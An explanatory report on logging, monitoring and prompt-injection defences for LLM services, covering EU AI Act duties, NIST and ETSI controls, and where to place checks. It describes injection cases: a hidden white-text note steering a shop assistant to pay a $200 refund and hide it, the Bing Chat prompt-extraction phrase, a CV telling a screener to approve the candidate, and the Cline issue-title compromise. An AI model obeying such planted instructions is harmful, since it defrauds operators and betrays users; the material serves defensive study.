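# Logging, monitoring and prompt-injection protection as required controls for LLM services

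## What an LLM service is and what these controls do

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it, one small piece at a time. An LLM service is a production application that sends text to such a model and uses the reply, for instance by showing it to a customer or passing it to another program. The term covers the model and everything around it, including the prompts, the search function, the user interface, and the tools, which are functions in other software that the service can run in response to the model's output. The service operator is the organisation that runs the service. Many operators rent access to a model from a model supplier rather than owning one.

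Laws and standards increasingly require service operators to have three controls. Logging records what the service did. Monitoring searches those records, or the live traffic, for signs of misuse or failure. Prompt-injection protection keeps hostile text from overriding the model's instructions, or limits the damage when it does.

### One request, step by step

Consider a support assistant at an online shop. It reads customers' emails, searches the shop's help articles and can issue refunds of up to $200. It makes 1,000,000 model requests a day, or about twelve a second. A customer writes that a $38 kettle arrived cracked, and the service handles the email like this:

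1. The service assembles the context, which is the whole text that the model will receive. First comes the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions on the assistant's role and the refund policy. Descriptions of the search and refund tools follow, and then the email.
2. The service sends the context to the model. The model's first output is a short structured text that proposes a tool call: search the help articles for "damaged item".
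3. Ordinary software in the service runs the search and adds the articles it finds to the context.
4. The service sends the longer context back to the model, which now proposes a refund of $38 on the customer's order.
5. The service's code calls the payment system, using the service's own credentials, and adds the result to the context.
6. A third model request produces the reply, and the service emails it to the customer.

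One email took three model requests, so the day's million requests would cover about 330,000 emails of this kind. The model only produced text, which the service's code turned into a payment. The step between the two is an enforcement point, a place where a control can inspect, block or alter what passes through. Others include the points where the email enters and the reply leaves.

The context also has several authors. The operator wrote the system prompt, the shop's staff wrote the help articles, and a stranger wrote the email. By step 4 the model has all of it as one piece of text.

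### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its operator's instructions. In a direct injection, the user types that text. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes an early case in which Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, told Microsoft's Bing Chat to ignore its previous instructions and asked what was written at the beginning of the document above. The chatbot revealed its hidden instructions.

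An indirect injection arrives in material that the service receives or fetches, such as a document, a web page, an email or the result of a tool call. The attacker needs no access to the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to check whether each CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

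The support assistant is vulnerable to the same attack. An attacker buys a $9 phone cable and emails to complain about it. Below the complaint, the attacker adds a paragraph in white text on a white background, written to look like an internal note. It states that a supervisor has reviewed the order, that the correct refund is $200, and that the reply should not mention the amount. A human reader would see only the complaint, but the service copies all the text into the model's context, including the note. If the model follows the note, it proposes a $200 refund. The service's code then pays the refund because the amount is within the $200 limit.

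That sequence doesn't look like a break-in, because the service used its own credentials, made a call it had permission to make and stayed within its limit. A thousand such emails would cost the shop $200,000 but make up about 0.3% of the day's model requests.

If the attacker had typed the same note into a chat window on the shop's website, the injection would have been direct. The operator can respond to a direct injection by blocking the user, but an indirect one may reach the service through somebody innocent, such as a customer who forwards a message from a fake courier and asks what it means.

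### Why there is no parameterised query for a model

Security engineers new to prompt injection often take it for a new form of SQL injection, and they are partly right. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and SQL injection makes a database treat input that should be data as an instruction. Suppose a website looks up orders by pasting whatever a visitor types into a query for all orders under that email address. A visitor who types an address gets the orders for that address. But typing a fragment of SQL, to the effect of "or where 1 equals 1", changes the query's condition so that it is always true, and the database returns everyone's orders.

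The parameterised query removes this flaw. The program sends the database a query with a blank in it, and the database determines the query's structure before it receives the visitor's text. The program then supplies that text separately to fill the blank, so whatever the text contains, the database can only compare it with the addresses it holds. The programmer does not have to recognise attacks or guess how they might be phrased.

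A model has no such blank, because it receives everything as one long string of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software cuts text. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), written for a Taiwanese IT forum, explains that the system prompt, the user's input and the retrieved documents do not differ in type within that string. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". The model predicts the most likely continuation from everything so far, so a sentence in an email can sway the prediction just as a sentence in the system prompt can. The operator may label the email as untrusted, but the label is also made of tokens. David C mentions research on detecting injections, training models to give priority to instructions, and marking which parts are data. On this view, all of it tries to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself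 lacks.

This argument is based on how models work and is not a proof. David C says it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. Training and marking can lower the odds that an attack succeeds, but the argument implies that they can't give the assurance of a parameterised query, where the attack fails whatever the attacker writes. If a defence for the support assistant failed against only one hostile email in 10,000, it would be excellent, but an attacker who sent 10,000 emails should still expect to get through about once, and would then know which wording to send again.

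David C prefers a different comparison, the "confused deputy", which is a privileged component that someone without its privileges manipulates into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that an LLM is inherently confusable, so designers should reduce both the likelihood of a successful injection and the harm it can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be unsuitable for it.

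### How often it happens

How often injections succeed is harder to establish than how they work. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, issued a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications. Prompt injection ranked first, as it had in both earlier editions.

This edition was the first to use a record of incidents alongside practitioners' votes. According to the software security company ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail for its classifiers to sort. The votes count for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have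 made the list on incidents alone.

OWASP attributes the low counts of injection exploits to a "defense effect": "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by the security vendor Invicti, accepts this explanation without question and takes low counts to mean that the defences are working.

That may be right, but the incident data cannot confirm it. The count would be just as low if attackers seldom tried, or if injections succeeded and nobody noticed. Some injections may also be recorded under another category, since one that leaks customer records is also a disclosure of sensitive information. A fraud against one shop's private assistant would probably never appear in a public vulnerability database. Distinguishing these possibilities would require the number of attempted attacks, which a list of incidents does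 not include.

Misinformation, meaning false output that people or programs act on, ranked near the bottom of OWASP's vote but near the top of the incident record. OWASP concludes that practitioners underrate this risk. That may be correct, and so may its decision to discount the record when a risk ranks lower there than in the vote. But an analyst who trusts the record only when it ranks a risk higher than the vote does is unlikely to find that practitioners overrate any risk.

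Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that prompt injection once seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers could largely avoid with care, but that this assumption proved false. He added that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that defences keep the count down, unless the effective defences lie outside the model. Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and OWASP (2026) names several security vendors among the project's sponsors. Such commercial ties are common in the field and are not evidence of bias, but they are another reason to want figures on attempts.

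So prompt injection's first place in the ranking is good evidence that experienced people worry about it, but poor evidence of how often it succeeds. How the attack works and what the operator's own service can do when manipulated are firmer grounds for concern. The third entry, excessive agency, is more informative here. It covers models with more functions, permissions or autonomy than their task needs. It rose from sixth place, and Invicti notes that the vote matches the incidents for this risk.

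The list also shows which risks controls on individual requests don't cover. Eric reviewed OWASP's recommended mitigations and counted six of the ten entries whose main defences belong on the request path. Supply-chain compromise and poisoned training data are not among the six, since a model that arrives already corrupted needs checks on where it came from.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installations. Its compromise in February 2026 combined a prompt injection flaw with excessive agency. The fullest account is *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), by the security researcher who found the flaw. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up a model to respond to new issues, which are reports that anyone with a GitHub account can post to a project. The workflow pasted each issue's title into the prompt and gave the model tools for running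 commands and editing files. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message and told the model to install a helper package before continuing. The model did so in every test on a copy of the project. Khan argued that an attacker could use this access to plant files in a cache shared by the project's build jobs, wait for the nightly release job to load them, and steal the credentials for publishing Cline.

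Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, followed up three times without a substantive answer, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow that day and began revoking its credentials, but deleted the wrong token. On 17 February an unknown person used the token that was still active to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate program that users had not asked for. Cline withdrew the release about eight hours later.

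The harm was modest. OpenClaw is not malicious, and a researcher at the security company Endor Labs judged the overall impact low (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). It is uncertain whether the intruder got in through an issue title. Khan presumes so, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses the word "reportedly". Khan's tests show only that a title was enough to make the model run a stranger's code.

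### Four questions and two speeds

Logging, monitoring, auditing and protection are easy to confuse because all four can draw on the same data, but people use them to answer different questions.

| Activity | Question | Example in the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | What happened? | The service records the email, the articles it retrieved, the model's output, the refund call and the result. |
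| Monitoring | Is something going wrong? | Staff receive an alert when refunds of exactly $200 rise well above their usual number. |
| Auditing | Did the controls work as the rules require, and what is the evidence? | A reviewer samples last quarter's refunds and checks each against its record and the policy then in force. |
| Protection | Should this input or action go ahead? | Software refuses a refund larger than the price of the order. |

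An organisation can do well on one of these controls and badly on another. Cline's build logs from 31 January to 3 February contained failures characteristic of a known cache-poisoning tool, but it was an outsider, Khan, who publicly drew attention to them. On 11 February Cline told Khan that it had audited every release since 21 December and found none that was unauthorised. As far as anyone has shown, that was true, but auditing releases did not test whether the old token still worked, and six days later somebody used it. Protection belonged much earlier in the chain of events. Khan advised Cline to remove the model's tools for running commands and editing files, because sorting bug reports requires neither.

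Monitoring can only detect activity that the logs record. David C advises operators to log enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls, and to watch for failed calls. An attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right. At the shop, a run of refused refunds from one sender could be the first sign that someone is testing different wordings.

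Controls also differ in when they run, which determines what they can stop. An inline control runs while the service is handling a request and can block or change it. A check just before the payment call that compared the refund with the order price would have stopped the $200 payment for the $9 cable. An asynchronous control runs afterwards on recorded data. It can raise an alarm or trigger a later response, such as suspending an account or switching off the refund tool, but only after the first payment has been made. Delaying the action can give an asynchronous control time to help prevent it. If the shop holds all refunds until the evening, staff can still cancel one flagged by a noon check of the morning's records.

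Inline controls can add delay to every request they examine, and each false positive holds up a genuine customer. Many also examine only one request at a time, so a $200 refund may look ordinary even if it is one of forty made to accounts opened the same week. An asynchronous control has the time and data to compare those refunds and identify the suspicious pattern.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, behaves a little differently on every run. Instead of adding more gates, Maccherone would have operators concentrate on detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. That is a fair description of the model's text, but a few lines of code can check a refund's amount, order and recipient without predicting anything about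 the model. Feedback also comes only after a failure has occurred. The shop can tolerate that when the failure is a clumsy reply, but much less easily when it is a payment or a leaked customer record.

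## Which laws and standards require the controls

No single law or standard requires every LLM service to log and monitor its actions and defend against prompt injection. An operator's duties come from four kinds of source and depend on where its users are, what the service decides about people, and what the operator has promised its customers.

| Source | Example | Whom it binds | Cost of ignoring it |
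|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The EU AI Act | Everyone within its scope | Fines, or an order to withdraw the system |
| Harmonised standard | prEN 18229-1 on logging, if the EU adopts and lists it | Nobody directly | The company must show in another way that it complies with the law |
| Government control catalogue | NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies and many of their suppliers | Loss of permission to run the system, or of the sale |
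| Contract | A customer's security terms, or the model supplier's terms of use | The parties | A claim for breach, or a lost customer or account |

The European Commission asks a standards body to write a harmonised standard in support of a law. Once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that the company meets the parts of the law the standard covers.

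Contracts can make any of these texts binding. A business customer may require NIST's controls, or a scheme such as OWASP's AISVS, the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix or HITRUST certification, even where no law does. But an operator should start with the law, and with its own role, its service's purpose and the service's launch date.

### Providers, deployers and high-risk services

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, explicitly requires logging for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the text with the July 2026 amendments marked. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU.

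A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act's term "operator" also covers importers and distributors, so it is broader than "service operator". The online shop built its support assistant on a rented model and runs it under its own name, so it is both provider and deployer. If it had bought a finished assistant from a software company, that company would be the provider and the shop only a deployer. The model supplier is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is a separate role with its own rules.

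These roles can change. Under Article 25, a company that buys a general chatbot and uses it to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the system's purpose. The original provider must then give the company information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices or lifts. Or its purpose may appear in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas. Several of them are jobs that companies now give to language models:

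- filtering job applications and evaluating candidates
- marking students' work
- assessing people's creditworthiness
- sorting emergency calls
- helping judges to research and apply the law

The recruiter's CV checker that David C used to illustrate indirect injection is therefore a high-risk system. A shop's support assistant, a coding assistant such as Cline and a tool that drafts marketing copy ordinarily are not, because Annex III lists none of these uses. The classification does not depend on how much damage a service could do to its own operator.

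Article 6 also exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for a human assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Even so, according to DLA Piper (2026), a supplier that markets a general-purpose system for recruitment or public-sector decisions may not be able to avoid high-risk status just by excluding those uses in its terms of service.

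### Who must create logs, and who must keep them

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify when the system could endanger people or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let the deployer monitor the system in use.

That duty requires the provider to build a capability. Articles 19 and 26(6) also require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs of what the system did. According to Osborne Clarke's text, both must keep them for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 18 separately requires providers to keep technical documentation, which describes how they designed and tested the system, for ten years.

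Both duties to keep logs cover only logs "under their control". If a software company hosts an assistant for the shop and all the records stay on its servers, the software company must keep them. The shop must keep any copies it receives. Records that only the model supplier holds, such as its own safety flags on each request, are a harder case. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Under the 2026 amendments, breaches of this paragraph can lead to fines. An operator that needs the supplier's records should make sure the agreement covers them and states how long the supplier will keep them.

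Providers must also give authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request. Where relevant, the instructions for use must describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Deployers must monitor the system according to those instructions. If they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authority.

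### Cybersecurity under Article 15

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to AI-specific attacks. The article lists poisoned training data, tampered components, inputs designed to make a model make mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws.

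The list doesn't name prompt injection, but indirect injection fits its wording well. A stranger who hides instructions in a customer complaint has no authority over the assistant, and the instructions are an input designed to make the model err. Direct injection is more arguable, since the person typing it may be a registered customer authorised to use the service. But a customer who may ask for a refund has no authority to rewrite the refund policy, and the opposite reading would leave the system open to anyone with an account.

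The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that is covered by that law and meets its requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the EU AI Act.

### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation cites the late arrival of standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities, as reasons.

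The regulation also makes a large exception for older systems. A high-risk system already in service before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation gives no examples for language models, and the rule is hard to apply to them because an operator may replace the model behind its service twice a year while leaving the rest of the code alone. It would be risky to assume that a new model is not a significant design change, since the model produces every output.

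### Two standards on logging

Two draft standards are meant to turn Article 12 into engineering requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation, while the European standard connects it to the Act and is the one intended to give a presumption of conformity.

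ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the international standard, covers what should trigger a log entry, what the entry should contain, and how to store logs and control access to them. Its triggers fall into three groups:

- Events in operation include software errors, unusual inputs, potential attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes.
- Automated monitoring adds detected attacks, bias, inputs outside the system's domain, and drift in the model's behaviour.
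- Human oversight covers interventions by people.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists the contents of a log entry. Most of the items concern errors, such as error codes, severity, retries and recovery steps, with time stamps, component names and user IDs as context. The fraudulent $200 refund produced no error, so it would be logged only because the draft also treats users' requests and outcomes as triggers for logging.

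The European draft *AI trustworthiness framework*, from CEN, requires the provider to identify hazardous situations and then decide which events to log and how much traceability the system needs. Traceability here means that an authority or the provider can use the logs to reconstruct how the system was working, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. If harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause, which may take much longer than six months.

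This approach leaves a gap in the coverage of prompt injection. The draft defines harm as injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Property damage counts only if it can lead to one of these, and a vulnerability in the AI system is a hazard only if it is itself a source of harm. An injection that made a credit assistant reject applicants unfairly would plainly be covered, but one that drained $200,000 from the shop through false refunds probably would not. An operator that logged only what this analysis required could therefore comply with the standard and still be unable to investigate a theft from itself.

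Neither standard was final when Smith wrote on 5 June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft, the last stage before publication, and an undated catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it as a final draft. The German standards institute DIN already uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its page *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but lists the German edition as a project. Anyone who wants to cite the international text in a contract should first check ISO's catalogue for a published edition.

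The European draft is further behind. It went out for comment in May 2026, and CEN plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the Annex III duties begin. It will give a presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal lists it. If the standards are late again, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity.

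### NIST's control catalogue

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls. Federal agencies must select controls from it for their systems, and cloud companies that sell to them generally meet some of the same controls. The catalogue applies to all kinds of information systems, so the last column below is an interpretation for the support assistant.

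| Control | What it requires | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| AU-2, event logging | Decide which types of event to log, and why | Model requests, retrieved articles, refund calls and refusals |
| AU-3, content of audit records | Record what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved | Each refund entry identifies the order, the amount, the email behind it and the result |
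| AU-6, review, analysis and reporting | Review the records at a set frequency for unusual activity, and report findings | Staff review refunds close to the $200 limit every week |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion | The credentials that pay refunds cannot alter the log |
| AU-11, record retention | Keep records for a period that the organisation sets | The shop chooses a period and documents the reason |
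| AU-12, record generation | Make the chosen parts of the system produce the records | The payment code writes the refund entry, whatever the model outputs |
| SI-4, system monitoring | Watch for attacks and signs of attacks | An alert follows a run of refused refunds from one sender |
| SI-10, input validation | Check that inputs are valid | Software checks that the refund is a number no larger than the order's price |

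The seven controls on logging and monitoring apply easily to an LLM service. SI-10 is the closest control on the list to prompt injection, but it applies only in part. NIST's explanation of the control mentions checking characters, length and numerical range, and screening input so that an interpreter does not treat it as a command. Software can apply such checks to the refund amount that the model proposes. But a customer's complaint can be any text, so format checks cannot distinguish it from the note asking for $200. An auditor who accepted a check on the email's length and characters as proof of SI-10 would still not know whether the service is protected against prompt injection.

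NIST plans to close this gap with overlays, which are sets of controls adjusted to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes five planned overlays, for LLM assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The project was called COSAiS until October 2026, when NIST renamed it to follow an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. As of 20 October 2026, the project page offered a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay from January 2026. It listed no finished overlay, and nothing beyond the concept stage for LLM assistants or agents. A supplier therefore cannot yet meet a contract requirement for "compliance with the COSIS overlay for LLMs".

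### ETSI's baseline and the rules for finance

EN 304 223, a finished standard from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. It was developed from a British government code of practice from January 2025, and its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to end of life. It includes indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software. System operators must log system and user actions to support investigations, and should analyse those logs for anomalies and security breaches.

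The standard is voluntary and a reasonable choice for an operator that wants a recognised baseline now. It does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, for which the Commission requested standards from CEN and CENELEC. It also does not set a minimum level of resistance to prompt injection.

Financial companies have further rules, some of which replace parts of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's text of Article 26 requires a bank using a high-risk system to keep the system's logs as part of the records it already keeps under EU financial services law. A bank that follows that law's internal governance rules also counts as meeting the Act's general duty to monitor the system. Its compliance team therefore has to check both financial law and the AI Act for the retention period.

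The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires EU financial companies to have ways of detecting anomalous activity promptly and to include certain terms in contracts with technology suppliers. These duties also do not depend on the high-risk label, so they cover a bank's support assistant even if it only answers questions about opening hours.

### The support assistant, with and without credit checks

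Even if some of the shop's customers live in the EU, the high-risk duties do not apply to the assistant, because refunding a cracked kettle is not an Annex III use. That could change if the shop lets customers pay in instalments and has the assistant judge who can afford to.

| Duty | Refunds only | With creditworthiness checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious (Article 50) | Yes | Yes |
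| Secure personal data (EU data protection law) | Yes | Yes |
| Build automatic logging (Article 12) | No | Yes |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | No | Yes |
| Resist manipulation by third parties (Article 15) | No | Yes |
| Test against thresholds set in advance (Article 9) | No | Yes |
| Monitor the system and report risks (Article 26) | No | Yes |
| Make a written agreement with the model supplier (Article 25) | No | Yes |
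| Follow NIST SP 800-53 or ETSI EN 304 223 | If a contract requires it | If a contract requires it |

The new duties would apply to the shop as both provider and deployer from 2 December 2027. If the shop launched the credit feature before that date, the duties would apply only once the design changed significantly.

It is unclear whether Annex III covers credit checks for buying a kettle in instalments. It lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, but under a heading about access to essential services. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines count mortgages and bank accounts as essential, but not premium credit cards. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* reads the same guidelines as covering any system intended to evaluate creditworthiness. The second reading is closer to the wording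 of the Annex III entry, and the shop would be prudent to plan for it. The exemption for low-risk systems is unlikely to help, because it excludes profiling, and an automated judgement of someone's finances is normally profiling.

The draft guidelines exclude systems used only for customer service, as ADVANT Nctm notes. An assistant that answers complaints and also approves credit would lose that exclusion. The shop could keep its support assistant outside the high-risk rules by putting the credit check in a separate system with its own model, logs and tests. This would not work if the support assistant passed its own assessment of the customer to the credit system, because it would still be taking part in the decision.

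The AI Act does not require logging or resistance to prompt injection for the shop's refund assistant, even though an assistant that can pay out $200 on a stranger's instructions is a more obvious target for thieves than the systems the Act does cover. These controls apply only if the shop adopts them voluntarily or agrees to them in a contract.

### How good must an injection defence be?

Even for high-risk systems, the EU AI Act leaves much of the detail of logging to the provider. Article 12 lists specific items to record only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces at a distance. For a credit assistant, it does not specify whether the log must include the full prompt, the retrieved documents or the model version.

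The EU AI Act is less specific about prompt injection. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity but sets no maximum attack success rate. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, but providers choose both the thresholds and the attacks. One company could pass by trying 500 published injections and allowing 5% to succeed, while another could fail its own 1% limit because it hired people to revise their attacks until something worked, even though the first company might well have the weaker defence.

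Two provisions limit the provider's freedom to choose its own threshold. Compliance must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so an authority could object to a threshold that competent companies easily exceed. The instructions for use must also state the level of cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, so a business customer can question that level. But for most Annex III systems, including credit assessment, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment, and no outside body has to approve the threshold before launch.

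The 2026 amendments are more specific about safeguards in one passage, which concerns a different harm. They ban AI systems that lack adequate protection against generating child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. Under a recital in the European Union's text, safeguards can include "runtime prompt guardrails", and measures should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This test is stricter than "appropriate" but still contains no figure.

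None of these texts sets a limit on false positives either. The shop handles about 330,000 emails a day, and an injection detector that wrongly blocked 1% of genuine ones would turn away about 3,300 customers daily. Both that detector and one that blocked almost nothing would satisfy a requirement to "protect against prompt injection", unless the requirement included limits on both false positives and missed attacks.

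## Where to place controls in the request path

A limit on missed attacks or false positives applies to a particular check, which can use only the data that reaches it. A detector that scans the email about the $9 cable has no access to the order. The code that calls the payment system can look up the cable's price but may never receive the email. The shop's engineers therefore have to decide where each check will run before deciding how strict to make it.

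### Seven enforcement points

A request can pass through seven enforcement points on its way from the customer's email to the shop's reply.

| Enforcement point | What passes through it in the support assistant | What a check can do best, or only, there |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The raw email and its sender | Link the text to one sender, and examine formatting before the service strips it out |
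| Retrieved text | Each help article, with its source | Reject one article and keep the rest |
| Assembled prompt | The whole context, just before the model receives it | Find problems that exist only in combination, such as an instruction split between two documents |
| Model output | The raw output, including any proposed tool call | Stop a suspicious output before the service's code acts on it |
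| Tool call | The function, its arguments and the credentials | Compare the exact action with facts in other systems, such as the order's price |
| Tool result | The data that the payment system or another tool returns | Confirm what happened, and catch hostile text before it enters the context |
| Final reply | The finished email and the address it will go to | Inspect exactly what the customer will receive |

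The points can overlap. The assistant fetches its help articles through a search tool, so the retrieved text and the tool result are the same point for those articles. Other services fetch documents before the first model request, without a tool call, so the two points are separate.

In the hidden-note attack, the evidence available to a check depends on its position. A check on the user input can detect that part of the email is white text on a white background, which is suspicious whatever the wording. The service then converts the email to plain text and loses that formatting, so a detector on the assembled prompt can judge only the wording. A check at the tool call needs neither the formatting nor the wording, because a $200 refund on a $9 order is wrong whoever asked for it.

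FINOS's *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, recommends filtering wherever information crosses a boundary. Its suggested output checks include looking for replies that are too long, in the wrong format or in an unexpected language. It also recommends watching for the model's standard refusals, since a series of them may mean that someone is probing the service with attacks the input check missed.

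Some checks can run before any request arrives. The shop can scan a help article when a member of staff saves it, so a scan that takes a minute doesn't delay customers. Scanning early also helps because, according to FINOS, search systems often store documents as lists of numbers that represent their meaning, which filters can't easily analyse.

### Gateway, library or supplier's filter

A gateway is a shared server that all model calls pass through. The security team can change a rule there once to update it for every application, and can collect the records in one format. Amazon Web Services' *GENSEC04-BP02 Sanitize and validate user inputs to foundation models* recommends a layer of this kind between the prompt and the model, along with limits on the size and rate of requests.

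A gateway cannot check or record calls that bypass it. For example, a developer who pastes the model supplier's access key into a script can call the model directly. The operator can prevent most such calls by storing the supplier's keys only on the gateway and blocking other servers from connecting to the supplier. Comparing the supplier's bill with the gateway's count of calls would expose many of the remaining cases, though not an employee's use of a private account.

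Tool calls are a larger gap. The shop's own code calls the payment system, so that call never passes through a gateway built for model traffic. The gateway handles the model output that proposes the refund, then the next model request, which contains the payment system's answer and comes after the money has gone. TrueFoundry, a gateway vendor, also offers checks before and after tool calls, but for calls that pass through its gateway using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Default settings can widen the gap. According to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the plug-in for Kong's gateway checks only input unless the operator changes the setting, so it would not check the output that proposes the refund.

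A library runs inside each application, where it can reach the application's data. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* describes one that runs the developer's own checks on the user's prompt, each tool call, each tool result and the final output. The shop could attach a check to its refund function and give that check access to the order. However, every team has to install, configure and update the library, and the security team may not know about an application that lacks it.

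Libraries also have gaps. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for an agent-building library, explains that input checks apply only to the initial user input and only for the first agent in a chain, so they would not check a help article that the agent fetched later. Output checks run only on the last agent. Checks attached to tools run on every call, but they don't cover hosted tools or some built-in ones, including the shell tool. For this reason, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to put validation "next to the tool that creates the side effect".

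The model supplier's built-in filters need the least work. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that examine the prompts and outputs of models that Microsoft sells through Azure, with optional detection of attempts to override the system prompt. These filters apply even to a developer's stray script if it uses the same supplier. But the supplier has no access to the shop's orders and may not be able to tell which parts of the prompt came from strangers. In an older version of the documentation, *Content filtering*, the detector for indirect attacks examined only text that the application had tagged as a document. That detector would skip a forwarded courier message if the shop pasted it into the prompt without the tag.

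Microsoft has also added enforcement points for the tool call and the tool result. They are in preview and available only for agents built in Microsoft's Agent Service. They work only with tools on a supported list, and Microsoft warns that a control configured for any other tool does not take effect. An operator could therefore turn on a setting to block indirect attacks in tool responses without any check being run. A guardrail assigned to an agent also completely replaces the one on its underlying model, so the agent loses any control that the new guardrail omits.

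The shop should use all three for different jobs. The gateway can apply the common checks and record every model call, the supplier's filter can catch some of what those checks miss, and a check inside the application can guard the refund function. If the shop can add only one at first, it should add the refund check, because a mistake in that function is the only one that costs $200 immediately.

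### What has to wait for a verdict

An inline check can finish before the model starts or run in parallel with it. OpenAI's agent library runs input checks in parallel by default, which saves time, but OpenAI notes that the model may already have run tools by the time a check fails. If one of those tools pays refunds, a refund may go out before the check can stop it, just as with an asynchronous check.

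An action the operator cannot undo should wait for the results of the checks on everything that led to it. For a refund, those checks cover the email, the retrieved articles and the proposed call itself. Low-risk text can go out while a check runs, or staff can review a sample later. A reply sent by email should wait for its checks too, because the shop cannot recall it.

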